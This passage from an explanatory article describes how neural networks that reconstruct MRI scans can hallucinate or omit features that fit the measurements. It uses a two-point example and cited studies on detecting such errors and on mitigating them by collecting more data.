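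This happens because, again, several answers fit the same evidence. Suppose a scanner measures only the combined brightness of two neighbouring points, and the total is 10. Healthy tissue might give 5 and 5, while a small lesion might give 9 and 1. A network that has learned mainly from healthy patients will probably draw 5 and 5 in both cases, so the lesion will be missing from the image.

One check is to calculate what the scanner would have measured if the reconstructed picture were correct. If the network had drawn 9 and 3, the total would be 12, which contradicts the measured total of 10. But 5 and 5 passes this check even when the truth is 9 and 1. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) demonstrates this problem on realistic scans. The researchers pasted details into brain images so that they barely affected the measurements. The network treated the slight difference as noise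 and left the details out. Careful network design cannot fully prevent this, because the measurements are almost the same with or without the details.

Gibbs ringing produces recognisable ripples, but features hallucinated by a reconstruction network have no such telltale pattern. According to *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025), they can closely resemble real anatomy, which makes them a serious risk for diagnosis. A radiologist's knowledge of normal anatomy gives little protection, because a network trained on normal anatomy tends to produce features that look normal.

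Software may be able to show where errors are likely. *CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) estimates which parts of a reconstructed picture are prone to hallucination, and explains why U-shaped networks, a common design for this task, are vulnerable. In its example from astronomy, a network added convincing details to an image of the sky. The MRI tutorial suggests reconstructing several types of scan of the same patient together. If the software keeps features from leaking between scans, a false feature is then less likely to appear in only one of them.

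Radiologists still have an advantage over heatmap readers, because someone can collect the missing data. In the example with two points, measuring the difference between them as well as the total would give the value of each. For a real patient, the extra measurement means a longer scan, so the doctor first needs a reason to doubt an image that looks normal.
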